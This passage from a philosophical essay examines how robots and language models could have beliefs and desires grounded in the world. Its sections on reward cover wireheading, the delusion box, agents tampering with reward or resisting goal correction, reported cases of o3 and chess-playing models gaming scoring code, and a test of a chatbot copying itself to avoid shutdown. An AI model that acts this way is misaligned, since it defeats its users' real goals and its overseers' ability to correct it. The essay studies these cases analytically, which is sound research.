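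Deciding whether to accept or reject an observation requires rules. Otto Neurath, a member of the Vienna Circle, allowed scientists to delete an observation report that contradicted their system. Popper objected that without rules for deleting reports, people could defend any system. A robot that may dismiss any reading as glare could believe forever that a door is shut. Its designer might instead have it accept "the door is open" after three matching readings and check again if it hits something. The designer would have to choose the number three, since the readings could not determine it.

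*Sir Karl Popper (1902-1994)*, an article sympathetic to Fries, objects that a failed test refutes a theory only if we can verify something after all. Popper can answer that a refutation is as provisional as the basic statement it depends on. This answer is consistent, but it means that the refutation ultimately rests on a statement that somebody decided to accept.

### Principles that nobody perceives

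Perception seems to be a source of knowledge, but judgments of necessary connection, such as the principle that every change has a cause, are harder cases for Nelson. As David Hume pointed out, we see one ball hit another and the second ball move, but we never see that it had to move. The principle isn't analytic either, because the idea of an uncaused change contains no contradiction. Nelson considers four accounts of where the principle comes from.

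| Account | Source of the principle | Nelson's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Logicism | Reflection on concepts | Reflection only clarifies what we know already |
| Mysticism | Intuition | The principle is not obvious, and we become aware of it only by abstract thought |
| Empiricism | None, because habit produces the judgment | Habit cannot produce the idea of a necessary connection |
| Criticism | Immediate knowledge that is not intuitive | Correct, because the others fail |

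In his view, many philosophers overlooked the last account because they confused immediate knowledge with intuitive knowledge. Knowledge is immediate if we do not infer it from other knowledge, and intuitive if we are also directly aware of having it. We could therefore have immediate knowledge that we discover only by reflecting on our judgments. Ross compares it to grammar, since native speakers form correct sentences by rules that they usually can't state. A linguist works out rules that would account for the sentences, and may later replace them with better ones. Ross thinks that philosophical principles should be open to revision in the same way, and that Nelson was too sure his results were final.

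Nelson's case against Hume is the weak point of his account. He argues that association can explain why lightning reminds us of thunder, but not why we expect thunder. This is hard to maintain for machines, because a program can count how often contact follows driving forward and use the count to predict contact without any idea of a necessary connection. Nelson is right that something has to be added to the counts, since no sensor reading shows that past frequencies will continue, but in the program that addition is a rule of calculation.

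Even if the idea of causal connection has its own source in the mind, it doesn't follow that this source provides knowledge, because people might naturally look for causes even where there are none.

This is one way of putting the charge of psychologism, which critics brought against Fries long before Popper did. Kant looked for such principles a priori, while Fries looked for them empirically, by self-observation. The historian Kuno Fischer objected in 1862 that nobody can recognise a posteriori what is a priori. *J.F. Fries philosophy of science the New Friesian School* replies that Fries used psychology to exhibit the principles, not to justify them.

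Nelson defends the procedure with an analogy from geometry. Mathematicians have proved that the parallel postulate does not follow from the other axioms. Their proof is *about* the postulate and does not support it. Now let C be the principle of causality, and let D be the following statement:

*There is a non-intuitive immediate cognition that contains the ground of C.*

C belongs to metaphysics and is a priori, while D belongs to psychology and is empirical. Nelson says that D has C as its object but is not the ground of C.

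This answers Fischer, since there is nothing odd about learning by observation that people rely on a principle they did not get from observation. But "cognition" is factive here, so D requires C to be true as well as relied on. Psychologists can establish that people expect every change to have a cause, but they cannot establish by studying people that every change has one. The geometrical proof does not have this problem, because it does not imply that the postulate is true. If we weaken D to a claim about what people rely on, psychologists can establish it, but Hume could have accepted it too.

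### Grounds in a robot

Nelson and Fries were writing about human reason, so applying their distinction to the door robot is an interpretation. Ross comes closest to making the comparison when he remarks that a brain could not learn a language without some hard-wired system for recognising which inputs matter, any more than a bathtub could work as a digital computer.

The meter's reading is the obvious candidate for an intuitive ground, because the controller receives it directly and does not infer it. Anything else the robot needs to reach a conclusion about the door is a candidate for a non-intuitive ground. These other candidates differ in how much later readings can change them.

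| What the robot uses | Where it comes from | What later readings can do |
|---|---|---|
| Meter reading | The sensor | Conflict with it |
| Prior probability of glare | The program | Revise it, given a sensor that detects glare |
| Default rule: assume no glare unless something indicates it | The program | Block its conclusion, but leave the rule in place |
| Set of hypotheses | The program | Favour some over others, but add none |

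The prior is the least like Nelson's principles. "Glare is present 10% of the time" is a fact about one building, while the principle of causality is supposed to hold everywhere and necessarily. The set of hypotheses is a better match, because the robot uses it to interpret every reading. If none of the hypotheses includes a trolley, no series of collisions will make the robot suspect one, because Bayesian updating multiplies each hypothesis's old probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, and a probability of zero stays zero.

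It is doubtful whether anything a designer or training process puts into the robot can be a ground. Suppose one engineer picks 10% by rolling dice, and another picks 50% in the same way. Each robot will use its number just as confidently, and the two may draw opposite conclusions from the same reading, although neither has learned anything the other has not. The dice rolls explain the robots' conclusions but are not reasons for them. Davidson would also deny that a number in a formula is a belief.

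But engineers do not usually pick such numbers at random. If an engineer measured the glare for a year and then entered 10%, the number depends on how much glare there was. A traveller who reads a timetable has good reason to expect a train, even if she has no idea how the railway company compiled it, and the robot's position is similar. Training can also make the number depend on the actual glare, without anyone measuring it. If a factory copies the controllers that get their robots through doors, those that greatly overestimate glare will rarely be copied, because their robots wait in front of open doors. Unlike the robot, the traveller can wonder whether the timetable is out of date. This may make her more reasonable than the robot, but the robot's number still seems to be supported.

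So an installed prior can have a ground, either somebody's measurements or a record of success and failure. Because that ground comes from experience, it isn't non-intuitive in Fries's sense, even though the robot's own sensors didn't supply it.

The remaining assumptions, such as the choice of hypotheses, are untested. A robot cannot learn without hypotheses, which justifies having some but not these in particular. Schiller's advice helps more. Even a robot that starts out 99 to 1 in favour of the shady model will favour the sunny one by about 16 to 1 after failing to get through the door eighteen times in twenty, so it hardly matters any more that its starting odds had no ground. But the method works only when the hypotheses predict different observations, and some models of the door never differ in what they predict.

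In the 1787 edition of his *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant considered something like an installed principle: a disposition to think in terms of causes, which a creator gave us and arranged to agree with the laws of nature. He rejected the idea because we could then say only that we must think of events as causally connected, not that they are connected. A robot's untested hypotheses are in the same position. An engineer can find them by reading the program, which is more reliable than the self-observation that Fries had to use, but she still has to look for trolleys to learn whether the hypotheses are true.

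## Whether desires can be fixed by observation or reward

Beliefs and desires have opposite directions of fit, which makes desires harder to ground. A learning robot can correct its belief that a door is open when an observation conflicts with it. But no observation of the door conflicts with the robot's desire for it to be open, and an engineer who looks at the door learns only whether that desire is satisfied.

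The object of a desire may also be something that nobody has observed. A robot could want a door to open that has never opened, so the content of the desire can't simply be whatever usually causes it. The robot also doesn't have to notice when it gets what it wants. Suppose it asks a caretaker to open the door at midnight, and someone switches the robot off at eleven. If the caretaker opens the door, the robot gets what it wanted, although it never finds out.

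It would be simpler if the robot just wanted its meter to read "open", but that is different from wanting the door to be open. Shining a lamp into the meter would make it read "open", and covering it with black tape would make it read "shut", whatever the door does.

| Situation | Does the robot get an open door? | Does it get the reading "open"? |
|---|---|---|
| Door open, meter clear | Yes | Yes |
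| Door shut, lamp aimed at the meter | No | Yes |
| Door open, tape over the meter | Yes | No |

Robots with these two desires may behave alike for years, as long as opening the door is the easiest way to get the reading. Their behavior differs once one of them can reach the lamp.

### Wanting as believing

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Plato, Aristotle and Kant all held some version of the view that desire aims at what the agent perceives or believes to be good. Perhaps, then, a desire is just a belief about what is good. De Lima, Lorini and colleagues (2024), in *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes*, add this idea to the semantics of belief bases. Their language has a special sentence for "the agent gets a reward", and their definition comes to this:

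*An agent desires p if and only if its belief base contains the sentence "if p, then I get a reward".*

Aversions work the same way with punishments. A state attracts the agent if it makes at least one of the agent's desires true, and repels the agent if it makes at least one of the agent's aversions true. A state can do both, so the logic can represent ambivalence.

De Lima and colleagues also call an agent realistically attracted to p if it is attracted to every state it considers possible in which p is true. If the robot believes the door is open, it considers no state possible in which the door is shut, so it is trivially both realistically attracted to a shut door and realistically repelled by one. The notion is therefore useful only for possibilities the agent has not ruled out.

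The definition of desire has advantages. An engineer can find the desire in the robot's memory, and the robot can desire things it has never observed, because it can store a conditional about any door. But suppose two robots store "if the door is open, I get a reward", and only one has a planner that looks for ways to make the reward sentence true. The other does nothing about its belief. It seems wrong to say that both want the door open, so the belief alone is not enough, and desire depends largely on the planner's special treatment of the reward sentence. The robot might also store "if the meter reads 'open', I get a reward". By the definition, it then desires both the open door and the reading, and nothing determines whether it wants one only for the sake of the other.

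The philosopher David Lewis raised a more general objection in 1988 and 1996. He considered agents with degrees of belief, for whom the thesis is that an agent desires p exactly as strongly as it believes that p would be good. He also assumed that learning that p is true should not change how strongly the agent desires p. The thesis and this assumption conflict. Suppose the robot believes there is a 50% chance that the door is open and, independently, a 50% chance that an open door is good. Each of the four combinations then has a probability of 25%.

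1. The robot learns that either the door is open or an open door is good (or both). This rules out one combination and leaves three equally likely ones.
2. An open door is good in two of the three, so the robot now desires an open door to degree 2/3.
3. The robot then learns that the door is open. Two combinations remain, and an open door is good in one of them, so the desire falls to 1/2.

Learning that the door is open has changed how much the robot wants it open. Lewis proved that the thesis leads to this kind of contradiction in all but trivial cases.

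Richard Bradley and Christian List replied in 2009 that we should separate factual propositions from evaluative ones. The problem in the example comes from a sentence that mixes the two. If the second requirement applies only to factual propositions, it is consistent with the thesis. De Lima and colleagues cite this result in a footnote and leave the corresponding analysis of their own logic to future work.

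If the robot can learn any factual proposition, the reply implies that no fact can change how much it wants the door open. Suppose it learns that it is in one of two worlds, one with the door open and one with it shut. If then learning that the door is open must not change the desire, the robot has to be equally confident in both worlds that an open door is good. The same holds for every such pair of worlds, so no fact can change this confidence. The robot would want the door open just as much after discovering that it leads to a lift shaft. That might be acceptable for things an agent wants for their own sake, but hardly for an open door, which it wants as a means to something else.

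### Wanting as predicting

Predictive processing is a family of theories in cognitive science according to which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the error in its predictions. It can do this by revising a prediction or by acting to make it come true. If the robot keeps predicting the reading "open" while the meter reads "shut", it can remove the error by opening the door. On this view the robot needs no desires, because a prediction that it does not revise leads it to act as a desire would.

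The standard objection is the dark-room problem. An agent that only wanted to avoid prediction errors could find a dark room and stay there, always correctly predicting darkness, but people and animals don't live like this. The door robot could similarly park in front of a wall and predict "shut" for ever.

In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum distinguish two replies that they think the literature has conflated. The older one gives agents optimistic priors, meaning that they persistently expect to be fed, warm and supplied with new information. A dark room violates these expectations, so the agent leaves.

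Colin Klein objected in 2020 that such expectations have to be both revisable and unrevisable. One example is the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water". If ordinary evidence could revise it, a long thirst would be evidence that it is false, and the agent might abandon the prediction instead of drinking. The prediction therefore has to be immune to evidence. But an agent that learns that the water is contaminated ought to stop acting on it. Adding an exception for every such case would make the list of conditions practically endless. An agent whose desires are separate from its beliefs can keep its beliefs about water and come to prefer bottled drinks. Klein builds on Lewis's remark that "Any values can go with any credences".

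Andy Clark has replied that a desire is a prediction about what we would observe if we acted in a certain way, and that the weight the brain gives the prediction determines how strongly it motivates us. This avoids a separate kind of state, but perhaps only in name. A robot that is to open a shut door needs to expect its sensor to read "shut" if it does nothing, and also to keep predicting "open" until it has opened the door. Something in the robot has to determine which prediction it revises to match the sensor and which it acts to fulfil, and this is the same distinction as the one between belief and desire.

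In the newer reply, the agent estimates the present state of its environment, then scores each course of action by its expected free energy. This quantity reflects how well the action should achieve preferred outcomes and how much uncertainty it should remove. Staying in a dark room scores badly on both counts. Junker and colleagues argue that such an agent has desires, because it can believe that it is in one state while preferring to be in another. Predictive processing therefore cannot explain all of agency with a single kind of mental state.

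This seems right, but it leaves open what the preferences are about. If the preferred outcomes are observations, as they often are in these models, a robot that prefers the reading "open" can satisfy that preference with the lamp.

### Wanting a signal

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that maximise the total of a numerical signal called reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the reward hypothesis as one of the field's dogmas. This hypothesis holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as the maximisation of such a signal. If it were true, grounding a desire would be easy, because the reward reaches the agent through its inputs like any other observation.

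Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, examined in 2011 what happens when an agent can control those inputs. They imagine a delusion box, a program that sits between the environment and the agent and can replace any observation with another. The agent chooses the program. The lamp is a very simple delusion box. They consider four idealised agents:

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
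|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward contained in its observations | Sets the reward permanently to 1, the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Early achievement of a goal defined by its observations | Produces the shortest series of observations that counts as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Number of correct predictions | Makes its own inputs predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Number of hypotheses about the environment that it can rule out | Avoids constant use, because the box tells it nothing new |

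The prediction-seeking agent in effect builds itself a dark room.

The argument for the reinforcement-learning agent compares two averages. Let P be the agent's probability that a delusion box exists, and let r be the average reward it expects in a world with a box if it leaves the box alone. Using the box brings at least P × 1. Not using it brings at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, even on the generous assumption that an agent without a box always gets the full reward. The agent therefore uses the box once

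*P > 1 ÷ (2 − r).*

If r is 0.5, the agent needs to be only about 67% sure that there is a box.

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become as sure as it needs to be. Their agents are uncomputable, so they can't be built, and Ring and Orseau argue for most of their results without fully proving them. The underlying point does not depend on these idealisations. The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal but still uses the box, because its goal is a function of what it observes.

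A designer may intend a reward to tell the agent that open doors are good, but *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that even an intelligent agent could never be sure of this. Suppose a camera watches the door and a computer sends a reward of 1 whenever the camera shows it open. The agent can suppose that it is rewarded for an open door, or that it is rewarded for whatever makes the computer send a 1. Everyday experience fits both hypotheses. If the agent holds a photograph of an open door in front of the camera while the door is shut, it still receives a 1, which refutes the hypothesis about doors. No observation can refute the other hypothesis. Readings could not decide between the shady and sunny models of the building, but here a simple experiment favours the hypothesis about the signal.

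Cohen and colleagues conclude that, under several assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent would intervene in how its reward is provided. The agent must think of hypotheses at least as well as people do, plan rationally, and lose little by testing the two hypotheses. It must not start with a strong bias towards the hypothesis about doors. Its actions must be varied enough to make interference possible, and it must be able to get past people who try to stop it.

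The assumption about bias looks vulnerable. Most parents want their children to be well, not merely to seem well, even though nothing people experience could refute the hypothesis that they care only about their own experiences. So a strong bias towards things in the world must be possible. But a designer would have to know how to build in such a bias, because the reward signal cannot produce it.

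Alex Turner made a more basic objection in 2022. Training uses reward to strengthen whatever processes in the network led to it. The finished system need not represent the reward or its purpose, just as a child paid to practise the piano may end up wanting to play well. Cohen and colleagues' argument concerns agents that treat reward as information about their goal and plan accordingly. It does not show that training produces such agents, though a system that plans well and has trained on reward for long enough might become one.

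### Wanting something in a model

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposes defining an agent's goal over its model of the world instead of its observations. He gives the example of his own dogs, which he can't see but believes are resting in the kitchen, reasonably happy. He cares about their happiness and assesses it from his mental model. Watching a film about happy dogs would change what he sees but not that assessment.

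His agent works in two steps. It infers the most probable model of its environment from its history h of actions and observations. It then calculates the utility of that history as

*u(h) = Σ P(z, given h and the model) × u(h, z),*

where z stands for a possible history of the model's hidden states and the sum runs over all of them. If a robot gives utility 1 to states with an open door and 0 to the rest, u(h) is just the probability that the door is open, given everything the robot has done and seen. Aiming a lamp at the meter does not raise this probability, because the history includes switching on the lamp.

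Hibbard proves that an agent in a small example will not delude itself. The agent gets utility by matching its action to a hidden variable, which it must infer from two other variables that it can observe or overwrite. At each step, the environment has a 1% chance of departing from its usual pattern. An agent that overwrote its observations would miss these departures and guess less accurately. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic environment, an agent that had learned the correct model would no longer need to observe the variables. He acknowledges that he argues from examples and does not prove the result for a broad class of agents.

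*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contrasts two kinds of agent. An agent whose utility depends only on the inner state of the world has no incentive to delude itself, whereas an agent whose utility is the reward it receives favours a delusion that fixes the reward at its maximum. But an agent that has to learn its utility function from evidence may try to steer the evidence towards a function that is easier to satisfy.

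Hibbard's proposal depends on the agent finding the right thing in its model. The designer has to write the goal before the agent has learned that model, so she writes a specification, such as a description or a picture, and the agent looks for something that matches. It may find nothing, or several things. For example, "whatever makes the meter read 'open'" matches both the door and the glare. Carol had the same difficulty translating the robot's stored value, but now she needs a translation for what the robot wants. The model also has to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who shoots himself while trying to dry his hair because his model mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, even though there is nothing wrong with his desire.

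An agent may be able to change its own goal as well as its inputs. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) treats these as separate problems. It uses diagrams, with arrows for causal influence, to look for paths from the agent's actions to its reward. An agent can have a reason to tamper with something as a means to reward only if that thing lies on such a path. An arrow shows only that one thing *may* depend on another, so a diagram can rule out a reason to tamper but can't establish one.

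In the main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its user wants diamonds, but the program mistakenly rewards rocks. The program gets corrected if the agent passes the user. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the values of rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1.

| How the agent evaluates its plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| By the rewards it will actually receive | Sets both values to +1 and collects everything |
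| By its present reward function, allowing for the effect of later changes on its own behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By its present reward function, as if it would never change | Lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |
| By what the user really wants, with the user's corrections as evidence | Goes straight to the user, then collects diamonds |

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) calls agents "hedonistic" if they judge the future by the utility function they will have then. Such agents have a reason to acquire goals that are easy to satisfy. An agent that judges the future by its present goals doesn't have that reason, but it may have a reason to protect those goals when its designer wants to correct them. A third kind of agent avoids both problems by planning on a false assumption about its own future.

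These results hold only if the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions, and if rewards depend on the state of the world rather than on the reward function itself. An agent that could win people's trust by showing them a friendlier reward function would have a reason to change its own. The results for the agents in the second and fourth rows also require that the reward function, or the user's corrections, carry no extra information about how the environment works.

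Everitt and colleagues give an example of input tampering in which a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. One remedy, proposed by Hibbard, is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs. Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent need not have a reason to tamper with its predictive model if it ignores future changes to the model when it plans. But the car will do its job only if the reward function interprets the car's beliefs correctly and the car's observations sometimes reveal whether it has arrived. The interpretation can fail when the model changes. The pair of numbers (0.9, 0.1) might mean a 90% chance that a door is open in one model and a 90% chance that it is shut in the next. If the reward function stays the same, a robot that wanted the door open will start trying to shut it.

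### When the agent replaces its model

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, asks what should happen to an agent's goal when the agent gives up the model used to define it. For example, a programmer might give an agent that knows only classical physics the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, and define that goal by the movement of atoms. If the agent then learns quantum mechanics, its new model may not include atoms. It would no longer be able to tell which states achieve the goal, even though nothing has shown the goal to be wrong.

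A goal stated in terms of observations would still apply after the agent's model changes, because the agent's inputs stay the same. De Blanc considers this unsatisfactory, since designers care about what the agent does to the world and reward is only a proxy for that. He looks instead for a translation φ that maps each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. If U is the old utility function, the agent can evaluate a new state by translating it with φ and taking the expected value of U.

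To find φ, he also looks for a translation in the other direction and asks how well each model can imitate the other. Translating a state from the new model into the old one, predicting the effect of an action there, and translating the result back should give roughly what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also agree about what the agent will observe. A search program adjusts both translations to minimize the total discrepancy.

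De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten searches, φ matched the new ends with the old ends, the new second position with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It divided the new middle position almost equally between the old second and third. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as one would hope. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

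The method also has a flaw that more computation would not remove. It requires φ, the translation between the two models, to depend only on their structure and not on the names of their states. Suppose a robot with only a light meter wants the door open, and it replaces the shady model of the building, in which glare is rare, with the sunny one. Swapping the door and the glare turns one model into the other, so a translation that swaps them has no discrepancy. A translation that leaves "the door is open" unchanged fits less well, because the probabilities differ. The method would therefore turn a desire for an open door into a desire for glare.

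This answer is obviously wrong, but nothing in the two models could show that it is. The robot would need some further record of what the goal was about, such as the designer's original specification or a history of getting through the door.

### Systems that pursue a score

Some trained systems already behave rather like the robot with the lamp. In June 2025 METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reported on cheating by OpenAI's model o3. Asked to make a program run faster, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring code had already calculated and returned it. When METR asked o3 whether the user intended such behaviour, it said no. Palisade Research reported the same year that some models, told to beat a strong chess program, edited the file that recorded the board position. METR's June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol describes a more recent case of a model pursuing the score at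 the expense of the task.

These reports are good evidence that a system can do what raises its score even when its users want something else. The system may want a high score, but it may also have picked up habits that training rewarded, without representing the score as a goal, or it may take the score to be the real definition of the task. The answer o3 gave counts against the last explanation, though training shaped that answer too.

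Part of the difficulty is that behaviour depends on beliefs and desires together. A robot that aims a lamp at its meter may want the reading "open", or it may want the door open and believe that bright light opens doors. An engineer can test the second explanation by letting the robot watch the door stay shut while the lamp is on. If the robot keeps using the lamp, she can reject that explanation, but the robot might still believe that the door opens whenever it looks away. The explanations that survive further tests are less and less plausible, and at some point it is reasonable to stop testing. As with the trolley that was there exactly 80% of the time, this depends on a judgement about which explanations are far-fetched.

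An agent's training history is only a limited guide to what it desires. On Papineau's theory, the content of a desire is the effect for which selection favoured it. Training favours whatever raises the score, but it does not follow that the agent desires only a high score. By the same reasoning, animals would desire only to have descendants, whereas they also want food, warmth and company. We therefore have to look for the more specific effect by which a state raised the score. If doing the task and getting a high score always went together in training, both are candidates.

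The same caution applies to reports that a system wants to survive. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) discusses a test in which researchers instructed a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs. They also gave it a company email with the news that it was about to be shut down because the company had changed its aims, and with information on how it might copy itself to another server. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton concluded, "They want to survive like we do." When Quanta Magazine asked him whether the chatbot had a survival instinct, he answered in terms of subgoals that any sufficiently intelligent agent would form. That is a weaker claim, since an agent can pursue survival as a means to something else without wanting it as people do. A chatbot that copies itself in this test might also just be following the instruction to promote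 renewable energy at all costs.

Ring and Orseau describe a case in which even a complete record of behaviour would not settle what an agent wants. They let the environment rewrite the agent's program and assume that the only possible replacement is a simple program that always receives a reward of 0. An agent that cares only about reward can use its delusion box to get the maximum for as long as its own program survives. If it acts optimally, it therefore behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its program. To tell them apart, someone would have to change the setup so that the replacement program also received the maximum reward. Then only the agent that wanted to preserve its program would have a reason to resist replacement.

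## Whether language models have beliefs grounded in the world

To find out what the door robot believes, an engineer can open its program and find the variable that somebody named "door open". A large language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text. Nobody wrote or named its internal states, so researchers have to measure them to find out what they do.

The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through many layers of calculation, which update each vector with information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a probability. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the prompt "New Orleans is in", after which a good model makes "Louisiana" likely and "banana" unlikely. During training,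 the model predicts the next token of an existing text, and a program slightly adjusts the model to make the actual next token more likely.

A network trained only on text has no sensors. It may contain a vector that contributes to everything it writes about doors, but the vector is connected to doors through what people have written about them. Even if the vector is about doors, the model may process "the door is open" to translate it, deny it or put it in a story, so a state with that content need not be a belief.

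### The vector grounding problem

Harnad asked how a computer's symbols could mean anything except to the people who read them. Language models calculate with vectors, but *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that much the same question applies to these vectors. A vector for "coconut" reflects which words tend to occur near "coconut", and this seems to connect the model to actual coconuts no more than a Chinese/Chinese dictionary would.

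According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller hold that nobody can learn meaning from linguistic form alone. They illustrated the problem in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers both people itself. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when someone asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so they assume an octopus that nobody ever detects. Its messages about coconuts still seem to mean something only to the people who read them.

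Part of the trouble is that researchers use "grounding" for several different connections. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects a representation of dogs to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Sensory or motor representations, such as an image of a dog |
| Relational | Other linguistic representations, such as those for "pet" and "furry" |
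| Communicative | What other speakers mean by the word, as conversation brings it into line |
| Epistemic | A store of information about dogs |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds only connect representations to more representations. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees but denies that they have solved the problem. On their view, Harnad's proposal fails because it grounds symbols in sensory images, and we still need to know what makes an image an image of a dog. This is a little unfair to Harnad, since dogs cause the images of dogs. But causation alone leads to the disjunction problem, so he needs something more.

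To weaken the intuition about the octopus, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything millions of people see, hear, feel and do. A network then learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. It would have excellent sensory representations of coconuts, but, like a language model, it would have been trained only on records that people left behind. The recordings carry far more information about the world than text does, but they treat this as a difference of degree. The example is a convincing argument that sensory data are not enough for grounding, but it does not show that text is enough.

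Text preserves some of the world's structure. When researchers showed GPT-3, a model from 2020, the numerical codes for a few colours, it could often work out the codes for others, so its representations of colour words probably reflect how colours are related. But a match in structure doesn't determine what the representations are about, because it is easy to find a mapping that preserves structure. For example, the shady and sunny models of the robot's building had the same structure, with the door and the glare swapped.

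*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) argues that if language models refer to anything, they do so because people's use of words to refer has left traces in the relations between words, and training turns these traces into stable numerical relations. On this account, it matters that people used "door" for doors, even if another mapping would fit the numbers equally well.

### Contact at second hand

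When the final version of their paper appeared in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière summarised their account in two conditions. A state must carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long causal chain. Evolution, learning or training must also have favoured the state because carrying that information helped the system persist or reproduce. The theory is teleosemantic, so it allows for misrepresentation.

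Critics of the first condition object that text reports the world only at second hand. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that people rely on such reports too. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it. On their view, a language model would be connected to uranium in the same way, through what people have written.

However, people who learn the word "uranium" by reading have already seen metals and felt weights, much as Harnad's system knew horses and stripes before it learned "zebra". A text-only model has no such experience and must learn every word from what others have written. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this complete dependence on others is a substantial difference. Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, still holds that ChatGPT lacks the direct sensorimotor grounding that would connect its words to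 what they refer to. He admits that its abilities surprised him and suggests that language has helpful biases that emerge only at a very large scale.

The two sides partly want different things from grounding. Harnad's 1990 test required a system to identify the things its symbols refer to, and a text-only model cannot pick out the open door in a corridor. But this inability may not matter if we only ask what the model's word "door" is about. People who can't tell an elm from a beech can still have false beliefs about elms.

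Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, argues that there could be pure thinkers, which think without any senses. Inferences would ground the content of their thoughts, and this content would be fully truth-conditional, meaning that it would specify what would make each thought true. This is easiest to accept for logic and mathematics. A pure thinker could presumably believe that there is no largest prime number, and Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that inferential relations may be enough to give "and" and "or" their meanings. But they would object that inferential relations are not enough for beliefs about doors, because indefinitely many networks of representations are equally coherent, and something outside the network has to select the one that fits our world. So Chalmers's argument removes one reason to deny that language models can think, but it does not explain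 how they could have beliefs about doors.

### What training selects for

Predicting the next token correctly is a success within language, so Coelho Mollo and Millière mostly rely on a later stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several answers to the same prompt by standards that include truthfulness. A second network learns to predict their rankings, and a program then adjusts the language model to produce answers that this network scores highly. Whether an answer is truthful depends on the world. Training should therefore preserve internal states that help the model give true answers, and the model acquires the function of producing true statements.

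The argument covers the raters only briefly. Training rewards answers that raters approve of, or that the second network predicts they would approve of. If most raters share a mistake, training will favor a state that reflects the mistake over one that reflects the facts, much as a robot rewarded for bright light will head for glare. A reply in the spirit of Shea's theory is that raters look things up, and that an answer's truth usually explains why they approved of it. This is plausible for answers about capital cities, but less so for a long medical explanation, where a confident tone may explain the approval better.

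Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that predicting text can sometimes be enough by itself. Networks that learn only to predict legal moves in a board game also encode the position of the pieces, and these encodings affect their predictions. This example avoids the difficulty about raters. But the moves in a game completely determine the position, whereas what people write about a door may not determine whether it is open or shut.

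Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the 2026 summary, objected that an industrial controller seems to meet the same conditions, since engineers tune its internal states until they guide its behaviour successfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, as Shea accepts that his toy robot represents its position. They do not claim that language models understand anything or have minds. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. One answer is that grounding makes error possible. If the account is right, a model's statement can be about uranium, and false, even if nobody reads it, although the model may still have no beliefs.

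### What images and tools add

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that adding images is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. A network that takes in pixels may learn only which patterns of pixels occur together. Attaching a language model to a robot's body does not change what the model's states are about if the model only translates commands for a separate system that moves the robot. Newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics train on images, language, bodily states and actions together. Some of their states persist because they help the system choose actions that have the right effect on the world, so these systems are in much the same position as the door robot with its charger in the next room.

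Camera images can also connect a model to the current state of a particular door, which general knowledge of doors cannot do. A text-only model has no state that depends on whether that door is open now, unless somebody tells it. A tool that lets the model query a door sensor can supply the same connection. The model can then check its predictions against the image or sensor reading, which is the kind of verification Sutton wanted, although glare in an image could still mislead it.

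When a language model uses tools, it is harder to say what has the belief. Suppose a model writes "the door is open" in an external file and reads the file an hour later. During that hour, the network may hold no record of the door. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content in such systems belongs to the network, to one component or to the whole system. They also raise the possibility that a model's states have contents that match no human concept, since training favours whatever distinctions help the model succeed. This would be a problem for researchers who look inside a network for a state that means "true".

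### Truth probes

The usual way to look for such a state is with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property off a network's internal activity. To make a truth probe, researchers give the network many sentences that they know to be true or false. For each sentence they record a vector x from inside the network, often the one for the last token at a chosen layer. They then look for a list of weights w and a number b such that

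*P(true) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))*

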